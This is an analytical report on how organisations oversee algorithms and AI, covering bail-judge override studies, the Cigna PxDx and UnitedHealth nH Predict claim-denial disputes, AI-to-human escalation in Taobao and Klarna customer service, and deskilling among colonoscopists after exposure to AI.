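The law gives judges only one aim when they set bail, which is to prevent misconduct before trial. Angelova and colleagues therefore studied bail rather than sentencing, where a judge may legitimately weigh several aims. They also tested whether judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 76% counting only missed court dates, 94% counting only new violent offences, and 91% weighting each offence by its cost to society. The less accurate judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since more accurate judges also tended to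 have smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm in each group.

These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, but they can't exclude aims that the court doesn't record, such as concern for a defendant's children. The study acknowledges that in such cases it could show only that a judge fell short of her legal task, not that she misjudged the risk. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also mentions reasons to let people override an algorithm even if accuracy suffers on average, including the legitimacy of a human decision, errors in the data and unusual facts that make a rule unreliable. A company that keeps overrides for such reasons should write them down in advance, because otherwise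 it can explain any poor result afterwards by an aim that nobody measured.

### Overrides in business, and when a company could copy the design

Angelova and colleagues compare their result with a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. Override rates didn't identify the bail judges with poor results, and a company can't know in advance which of the two cases it resembles.

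*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments on people working with AI across a wider range of tasks. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. The bail study adds that the result can vary between colleagues who do the same job with the same algorithm.

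An insurer could copy the bail design if its software gives each new claim to whichever reviewer is free. The design would not work if senior staff get the difficult claims, or if one reviewer handles all the claims from one region, because differences in results might then come from the claims rather than the reviewers. It also needs some reviewers who approve nearly everything in the low-risk group, because otherwise the insurer would have to extrapolate too far beyond the data.

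Even large companies can have too few cases to measure a reviewer's skill reliably. If 16% of a reviewer's approved cases go wrong and she has approved 500, the margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average effect of the judges' discretion. To reduce the margin to one point, she would need more than 5,000 approved cases. A company with six reviewers might learn something about the team as a whole, but it would be unwise to base reviewers' bonuses on these rates.

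The company also needs an outcome that people agree on. Courts record missed court dates, but people may dispute for years whether an insurer should have paid for an operation. Where there is no agreed outcome, it is more realistic to have experts review a sample of overrides.

A company that doesn't already assign work to staff quasi-randomly can run an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in which judges decided some bail cases with a risk score and others without it. This shows what the score adds to a judge's decisions, though the trial can't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants at a car spare-parts retailer override its software. Stock decisions suit such a test well because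 the retailer can compare profits on products where merchants may override the software with profits on products where they may not.

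## Health insurers whose reviewers rarely overrule the algorithm

Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it. American health insurers are accused of overriding theirs too rarely. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, alleging that software decides which claims to refuse and that the doctors who should check its decisions simply sign off on them. Both companies dispute this.

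### Cigna's PxDx

Many American states require one of an insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna handled these reviews for cheap, common tests, using internal company documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous.

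Cigna's software, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), used a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted each test or procedure. If a patient's diagnosis didn't match, the software marked the claim for refusal. State regulators expected a medical director to then examine the patient's records and make a decision. Former employees said the directors instead signed refusals in batches without opening any files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

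According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Reviewing them at five minutes each would have taken her about five years.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis code. It also said that PxDx never stops anyone from getting care, because the review takes place after treatment, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna's account of the approvals could well be true, since the same list identifies both the claims that match and those that don't. The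 dispute is over what the doctors did with the claims that didn't match.

One company presentation helps explain why the doctors might have done very little. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, proper review would have cost more than the refusals saved. Cigna added the test. A director who saw only the $2.4 million estimate would not have known that the saving depended on almost nobody reviewing the claims.

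Several lawsuits followed, and Cigna was still fighting one in 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the federal health insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of therapy in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth delegates these decisions to naviHealth, which it bought in 2020 and has since renamed. Its nH Predict tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database to estimate the length of stay, among other things.

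According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose the dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator can extend coverage but not end it. A coordinator who cannot establish that the stay is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. UnitedHealth says that the physician decides from the patient's own records and Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict, and that the tool therefore does not decide coverage.

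The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that an algorithm decided coverage in place of doctors. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the refusal but denies nearly all of the complaint's allegations about its conduct.

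Even if UnitedHealth's account is correct, nH Predict has some influence on coverage because it affects when someone considers ending it. A patient whose next review is on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than one whose next review is on day 21.

The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over many of the documents the plaintiffs wanted. It expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

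The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth points out that the investigation also covered other tools. The increase alone cannot show whether nH Predict, another tool or a policy change caused it.

As of UnitedHealth's answer of 4 September 2026, the court had not certified a class. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

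### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had pressed employees to use the technology to cut costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. The most relevant detail for override rates comes from HEALTH CARE un-covered, which writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

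UnitedHealth argued in court that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse coverage. It also offered documents to show that its physicians' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or refuse. The court still ordered it to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors dating back to November 2017. These records may show exactly how the target worked, but so far the target has only been reported in the press, not established.

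A 1% target would leave very little room for judgement. If it applied to each patient and naviHealth counted in whole days, staff could not depart from the prediction by even one day unless the predicted stay was at least 100 days. If it applied to a coordinator's average, some patients could stay longer only if others left earlier. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days, or 300 days in all. The target allows a difference of 3 days. If four of the patients need 5 extra days each, the coordinator has to cut 17 days from the other patients' stays.

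Under such a target, a low override rate does not show whether staff think the algorithm is right. A coordinator who disagrees with a third of the predictions but fears for her job will have nearly the same override rate as one who agrees with them all. The rate is useful only if staff can disagree without a penalty.

The target could also distort the accuracy figures in the board's papers. Suppose the algorithm predicts 15 days for a patient who needs 20. If coverage ends on day 15 and the patient goes home, the company records a 15-day stay and a perfect prediction. The more closely staff follow the algorithm, the more accurate it appears. If the company later trains the algorithm on these stays, the algorithm will learn to predict 15 days for similar patients. A board that receives an override rate should therefore ask whether anyone's pay, appraisal or job depends on agreeing with the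 AI.

### Seconds per case

Review time is easy to measure, because most claims software already records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. It is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a patient's file in the 1.2 seconds recorded for Cigna's doctors, so either they did not read the files or they read them at a time that was not recorded. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a doctor read the file, since the doctor may have left it open while doing something else.

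Average review times can hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer spends one second on 90% of cases and ten minutes on the other 10%, her average is about a minute, which might look acceptable for simple claims. It would be better for the board to see the share of refusals that took less time than a person needs to read the record, and the share in which the reviewer opened the record at all. Software that lets reviewers sign claims in batches should also report batch sizes, because dividing ten seconds by 50 claims gives a time per claim that doesn't correspond to any actual review.

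Some decisions take only seconds. If a hospital bills twice for the same scan, a reviewer may need only the two invoices. A company should therefore set a separate minimum time for each kind of case, based on how long careful reviewers take. According to ProPublica, Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, which rewards the speed that a board should worry about.

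### Near-total agreement

Reviewers may almost never overrule an AI because they are careless or because the AI is almost never wrong. If 1% of its recommendations are wrong, flawless reviewers would agree with it 99% of the time. The same agreement rate would be alarming if 10% of the recommendations were wrong.

To tell these cases apart, the company needs an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. It can then calculate the best that its reviewers could possibly have done:

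- Highest possible error catch rate = override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong

Suppose auditors find that 5% of the algorithm's recommendations are wrong, while reviewers override 0.1% of all recommendations. Even if every override was right, the reviewers caught at most 2% of the errors. The company can calculate this limit without checking any individual override, so it is a good first test for a board whose management has never measured override quality.

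The public figures on Cigna don't allow this calculation. The former doctors said the numbers in the company's spreadsheet were refusals, and ProPublica could not establish how many PxDx claims Cigna approved. The speed of review and the former employees' accounts still strongly suggest that reviewers almost always agreed with the algorithm.

### Reversals on appeal

The share of appeals that patients win covers only the refusals they appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all refusals. The Lokken complaint treats it as one when it says that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure comes from the share of appealed refusals that the insurer reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 refusals untested.

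Larger datasets have the same problem. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests for advance approval. Patients appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of the appeals.

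The table scales each of the three sets of figures to 10,000 refusals. It counts a reversed refusal as wrong and an upheld one as right. The second-to-last row counts every refusal without an appeal as right, and the last row counts them all as wrong.

| Per 10,000 refusals | All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | As alleged in Lokken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 1,150 | 1,800 | 20 |
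| Reversed | 928 | 1,710 | 18 |
| Upheld | 222 | 90 | 2 |
| Never appealed | 8,850 | 8,200 | 9,980 |
| Lowest possible share wrong | 9% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Highest possible share wrong | 98% | 99% | almost 100% |

For Medicare Advantage as a whole, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case 80.7% overstates the share of all refusals that are wrong. But patients also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. Appeals over nursing facilities took six days on average, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, and patients spent those days waiting in hospital. An 85-year-old recovering from a stroke may be too weak to argue.

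Trends in reversals are also hard to interpret. KFF found that the share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If appeals had succeeded equally often in both years, reversals per 10,000 refusals would have grown by about half, even if the refusals were no worse. An insurer could also reduce its reversals by making it harder to appeal.

Appeal decisions aren't always right either. An insurer may reverse a refusal because the patient's doctor has sent a missing document, or it may uphold a refusal that was wrong. ProPublica describes a physician, Nick van Terheyden, whose blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his first appeal because he had no earlier record of the deficiency, though he could hardly have had one without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Appeals also miss cases where an insurer paid for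 unnecessary care, because hardly anyone appeals against an approval.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility refusals that were appealed, and concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care. That conclusion is fair, but the reversals are not evidence against the nH Predict algorithm. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before these refusals. If so, naviHealth's staff made the refusals without it, and replacing it would not have solved the problem.

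A company can remove most of this uncertainty by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the doctors found that 30% of a sample of 400 were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. Applied to the Medicare Advantage figures, this hypothetical result would put the share of all refusals that were wrong at about 36%, rather than somewhere between 9% and 98%.

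### What the law requires of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not itself refuse, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must periodically review its performance and outcomes.

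The law's wording covers simple software as well as machine learning, so it probably applies to a matching list such as PxDx. The law sets no minimum review time or expected override rate. But a physician who never opens the patient's history can hardly have considered it, so a log of which records reviewers opened would be useful evidence of whether an insurer complies.

Older rules impose similar requirements. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that state law requires medical directors to be objective and flexible in each case, which would be difficult if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". SB 1120 would probably do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. But the federal rules for those plans also require a physician or other suitable professional to review any refusal on medical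 grounds, and require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. UnitedHealth says its physicians do both.

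## Escalations from AI to staff in Alibaba's customer service

In customer service, an AI agent may finish a conversation that no employee sees, so the company relies on software or a supervisor to notice which customers need a person. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well this worked on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. Their experiment covered 680,676 customer chats in August 2024.

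### The AI agent and the experiment

In 2024, Taobao's roughly 38,000 service workers were freelancers who worked remotely and answered about three customers at a time by text. The AI agent, built on a large language model, used a customer's orders and earlier messages to identify the problem, asked questions, and followed the same written procedures as the staff. It could take only standard problems, which made up about 6% of the chats in the study. A person supervised each of its chats while also serving other customers.

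A chat could reach the supervisor in three ways. In a technical escalation, an algorithm detected that the AI could not handle the customer's problem, for example because the customer had changed the subject. In an emotional escalation, another algorithm detected frustration or doubt in the customer's wording. The supervisor could also take over without waiting for an alert. In each case, the supervisor finished the chat.

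Alibaba used employee IDs to randomly assign 647 workers to two groups. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them worked with the AI and 345 without it. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first half of August, when nobody had the AI. They measured chat length, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and the customer's rating of the service from 1 to 5. Across all chats, the average length was just under eight minutes, customers came back after 43% of them, and the average rating was 3.57, although only 17% of chats received a rating.

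In the standard chats, the AI cut the duration by about 15% and lowered ratings by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but a similar rise was statistically significant when the data were analysed by the hour instead of by the day. The paper's conclusion that the AI hardly affected how often customers got their problems solved is therefore less secure than its conclusion about ratings.

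Workers who had the AI also did slightly better in the chats it couldn't take. Those chats became 2% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. Since they made up 94% of all chats, the overall average rating did not fall. A board that saw only this average would not have known that customers who dealt with the AI were less satisfied.

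### Results by type of escalation

About 65% of the AI's chats ended up with a person. The table compares each group of chats with similar ones that workers without the AI handled from start to finish:

| What happened | AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | +0.4* | −0.01* |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
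| Supervisor stepped in first | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2* | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −48% | −0.6* | −0.86 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The paper reports changes in duration of 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when they are small. The table shows the exact percentage changes, so the 0.408 for emotional escalations becomes e^0.408 − 1, or about 50%.

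When staff took over because the AI had reached the limit of its ability, they kept service quality steady, but customers spent more time in the chat. Staff may still have saved time, because the chat's duration includes the part the AI handled. Staff were much less able to repair the service when customers were already upset. Those chats lasted 50% longer, and the customers came back to customer service more often and gave ratings almost a point lower.

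Chats without escalation took about half as long as those handled by people, and customers came back about equally often, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the AI communicates. Some of these customers may also have wanted a person and never reached one, but the researchers didn't check for that.

### How far each comparison is causal

Because workers were assigned at random, the AI very probably caused the effects on standard chats, other chats and all chats together. The results by type of escalation are weaker evidence, because escalation types were not assigned and chats that people handled from the start have no type. Wang and colleagues therefore matched each AI chat with a human-handled one that had begun similarly, using factors including the kind of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's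 history and the worker's past results.

The −0.93 probably overstates the damage, because chats that begin alike can still develop differently. Some customers may get angry whoever serves them, because Taobao won't give them the refund they want. If the AI serves them, their chats become emotional escalations, while the matched chats mostly involve customers who opened with a similar message and stayed calm. The escalated chats would get worse ratings even if the staff handled them perfectly.

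For chats without an escalation, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because these chats went smoothly enough to raise no alert, while the chats they were matched with include some that went badly. The AI's true effect on ratings in these chats may therefore be more negative than −0.86.

The four effects on ratings, weighted by the number of chats, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. The overall fall is therefore credible even if the division between types is not exact. On these figures, about two-thirds of the fall comes from chats that nobody escalated and less than a fifth from emotional escalations, so a company that improved only its handovers would leave most of the fall in place.

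A further problem is that supervisors chose the chats in which they stepped in first, and may have preferred customers they thought they could help. The difference in repeat contacts between these chats and the emotional escalations, about 9 percentage points, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point difference in ratings could be.

### Timing

On average, the AI had handled 57% of the exchanges in a chat before an emotional escalation, compared with 35% before a technical one and 40% before a supervisor stepped in. Conversations with upset customers had often been going badly for some time before staff took over.

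Staff also seem to have tried less hard with these customers. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, compared with about 10 in the other escalated chats. A language model labelled staff as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 57–58% of the other two types, but as equally empathetic in all three. The paper suggests that staff give up when a chat looks beyond repair. That is plausible, but staff who join late may also have fewer questions left to ask. Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid for standard chats by volume, whether the AI or a person finished them, and the paper mentions a quality bonus only for the other chats.

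Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters most, but their experiment didn't vary the timing, so it can't separate the effect of a late handover from that of an angry customer. A company could test this by setting the alert to go off at milder signs of frustration in a random half of its chats. Staff would then reach some customers sooner, but would also interrupt more chats that the AI could have finished.

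The paper also considers giving supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with frustrated customers and could become less familiar with ordinary service work, and the company might lose the improvement in its other chats.

### Escalation precision and missed escalations

Wang and colleagues don't report how many escalations were necessary, so nobody can calculate precision for Taobao from the published figures. The calculation itself is simple. Suppose a company's AI handles 1,000 cases, of which 100 need a person. It escalates 150, and 80 of those needed it:

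- Escalation rate = escalated cases ÷ all cases = 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15%
- Escalation precision = escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all escalated cases = 80 ÷ 150 = 53%
- Share missed = cases that needed a person but did not reach one ÷ all cases that needed one = 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

A precision of 53% may be too high, even though it looks poor. If a handover costs $5 of staff time and a missed escalation costs $100 in refunds and lost business, the 70 unnecessary handovers cost $350 and the 20 missed cases cost $2,000. At those costs, the company should hand over any case with more than a 5% chance of needing a person ($5 ÷ $100), although most cases near that threshold won't need one.

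The staff who take over can record whether each of the 150 escalations was necessary. A random sample of 100 of the 850 cases the AI closed would contain, on average, about two that needed a person. It would have an 8% chance of containing none, so finding none would not show that the AI had missed none. The company also needs a written rule for what counts as needing a person, such as a customer asking for one or a refund above the AI's limit. Otherwise the share missed will depend on who reviews the cases.

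Repeat contacts are a warning sign that is easier to track, but they also happen after good service. The rate across all of Taobao's chats was 43%, so a company would learn little from its own rate without comparing it with the rate for similar cases that people handled.

### When the escalation rate falls

A falling escalation rate can mean that the AI has improved, that someone has raised the threshold for an alert, or that supervisors have stopped paying attention. Suppose staff also watch the AI's chats and take over 30 more of the 1,000 cases, 15 of which needed a person. That makes 180 escalations and leaves 5 missed cases. In the next quarter, escalations fall to 150:

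| Per 1,000 cases | Before | Better AI | Raised threshold | Inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that need a person | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Escalated by the AI | 150 | 125 | 120 | 150 |
| Taken over by staff | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| All escalations | 180 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Escalations that were needed | 95 | 67 | 85 | 80 |
| Escalation precision | 53% | 45% | 57% | 53% |
| Missed escalations | 5 | 3 | 15 | 20 |

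Precision is misleading here because it falls when the AI improves and fewer cases need a person, and rises when a higher threshold leaves more customers without help. The number of missed escalations distinguishes a better AI from a raised threshold or inattentive staff. To tell the last two apart, the company has to count the AI's escalations and staff takeovers separately. It should also keep a dated record of threshold changes.

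Managers may have a reason to raise it, because many companies track containment, the share of conversations that the AI closes without a person. The trade publication CX Today warns that rewarding containment above all else can leave customers with unsolved problems. A containment target would affect escalations much as naviHealth's reported 1% target would affect overrides.

### Waiting times and customer groups

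An escalation doesn't help a customer who gives up before anyone answers. On Taobao, each AI chat already had a supervisor, and the study gives no figures for queues. In many companies, an escalated customer joins a queue, and a small rise in escalations can lengthen it a great deal. In the simplest textbook model, with one employee, random arrivals and chats of very uneven length, the average wait is:

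- Average wait in hours = arrivals per hour ÷ (capacity per hour × (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour))

If an employee can finish 10 chats an hour and receives 8, customers wait 24 minutes on average. If she receives 9, they wait 54 minutes. Real service centres share work among many employees, which shortens waits, but waits still grow quickly as staff approach full capacity. Unnecessary escalations therefore also delay the customers who need help.

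An average wait time can be misleadingly short if it leaves out customers who gave up. If 80 customers get an answer after 2 minutes and 20 give up after 15 minutes, the average is 2 minutes for answered customers but 4.6 minutes for everyone. A board would learn more from the share of escalated customers who waited longer than a set limit, with those who gave up counted separately.

Alerts may also work less well for some customers. Wang and colleagues recorded whether customers were VIPs and how long they had used Taobao, but report no separate results for these groups. An algorithm that looks for frustration in people's wording may miss customers who stay polite or write in a second language. The language model that labelled Taobao's transcripts made a similar mistake when a customer said "Hello" before asking why a promotion didn't work. It rated the message as neutral, but human readers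 saw mild frustration.

In the example with 20 missed cases, suppose 80 of the 100 customers who needed a person wrote in the company's main language, and the AI missed 8 of them and 12 of the other 20. The AI then missed 20% of cases overall, but 10% in the first group and 60% in the second. To find such a gap, a company may have to read many more closed chats from smaller groups.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has published far more about its AI customer service than most companies. In February 2024 it launched an assistant powered by OpenAI. OpenAI reports that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month (two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats), did the work of 700 full-time agents, and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Klarna also said that repeat inquiries fell by 25% and that customers resolved their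 issues in less than 2 minutes instead of 11, according to TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*.

These results look better than Taobao's, but Klarna didn't assign customers at random. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that people could still choose a human and that those who chose the chatbot were very happy with it. Customers with difficult problems may have chosen a person more often, which would raise the chatbot's satisfaction score. TechRadar suggests that repeat inquiries may have fallen partly because people didn't want to deal with a chatbot. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to human support, so some of its conversations may have been little more than a handover.

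The savings are also hard to attribute to the assistant. Klarna said in the filing for its stock market listing that the assistant had saved $39 million in 2024, The Information reported. But Fintech Takes points out that customer service and operations costs had already fallen from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed. They fell by less in 2024, to $203 million. This trend doesn't show that the assistant saved $39 million, though the figure could still be right, because costs might otherwise have risen with the number of customers.

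In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports these remarks. However, the pilot had only two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), published that September, reports that Siemiatkowski said the company had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course.

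The published indicators hardly changed while this happened. A Klarna spokesperson told CX Dive in 2025 that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries and that repeat issues were down 25%, the same figures as at the launch. CX Dive reported that in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. These statements don't include the share of customers who needed a person and did not reach one, or how long those who did reach one waited.

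## Colonoscopists working without AI after they had grown used to it

An escalation only helps if the person who receives it can still do the work without the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether experienced doctors could. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations before they had AI, and in 22.4% a few months later on days when the AI was off.

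### The doctors, the AI and the fall in detection

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI, an Olympus product called ENDO-AID, analyses the video and marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, but it can only mark growths that the doctor brings into view.

Hospitals commonly judge the doctors who do this work by one ratio:

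- Adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

A higher adenoma detection rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer. But many patients have no adenoma, and nobody knows exactly how many, so the rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them.

The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Their centres introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, as part of a randomised trial, the equipment switched the AI on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from about three months before the introduction with those from three months after it, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the AI was introduced.

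| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

### Whether the AI caused the fall

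The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients, and the two groups in the later period should be similar. The comparison between the earlier and later periods lacks this safeguard, and it has no control group of centres that never introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Age matters because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But age could explain the whole fall in detection only if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by about 29 percentage points, which is implausible when the median moved by three years. The share of men also rose, which should have increased detection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However,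 the reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways that no adjustment could correct.

On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. The total workload probably rose by less than this, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, not the screening ones that had stopped. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were rushing. Another possible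 explanation is that patients from the waiting list were less likely to have adenomas.

The results with the AI on give another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. Doctors detected adenomas less often with AI (25.3%) than the same doctors had without it a few months earlier (28.4%). This difference could be chance, but lost skill alone would mean that they did worse with AI than they had once done without it, even though a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. A change in patients or working conditions would explain why the later detection rates were low both with and without AI. But if the later patients were healthier, they should also have had fewer advanced adenomas (the larger or more abnormal kind), and the average number found per unaided examination hardly changed. Advanced adenomas were too rare for this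 to settle the question.

The fall also varied between centres. At one, unaided detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. At the other three together it fell by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance, although leaving out the centre with the largest fall necessarily makes the overall fall look smaller. Detection fell at all four centres. Budzyń and colleagues note that centres with high initial rates may have been partly lucky, which would make a later fall likely, but by the same reasoning the centres with low initial rates should have improved.

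Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits might have changed instead. A doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively when there are none. Patients are no better off if the cause is habit, but a hospital could probably correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed a milder interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters,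 Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to provide definitive conclusions, and called for rigorous trials. That is a fair description of the evidence. AI may well have caused part of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

### Studies that found no fall

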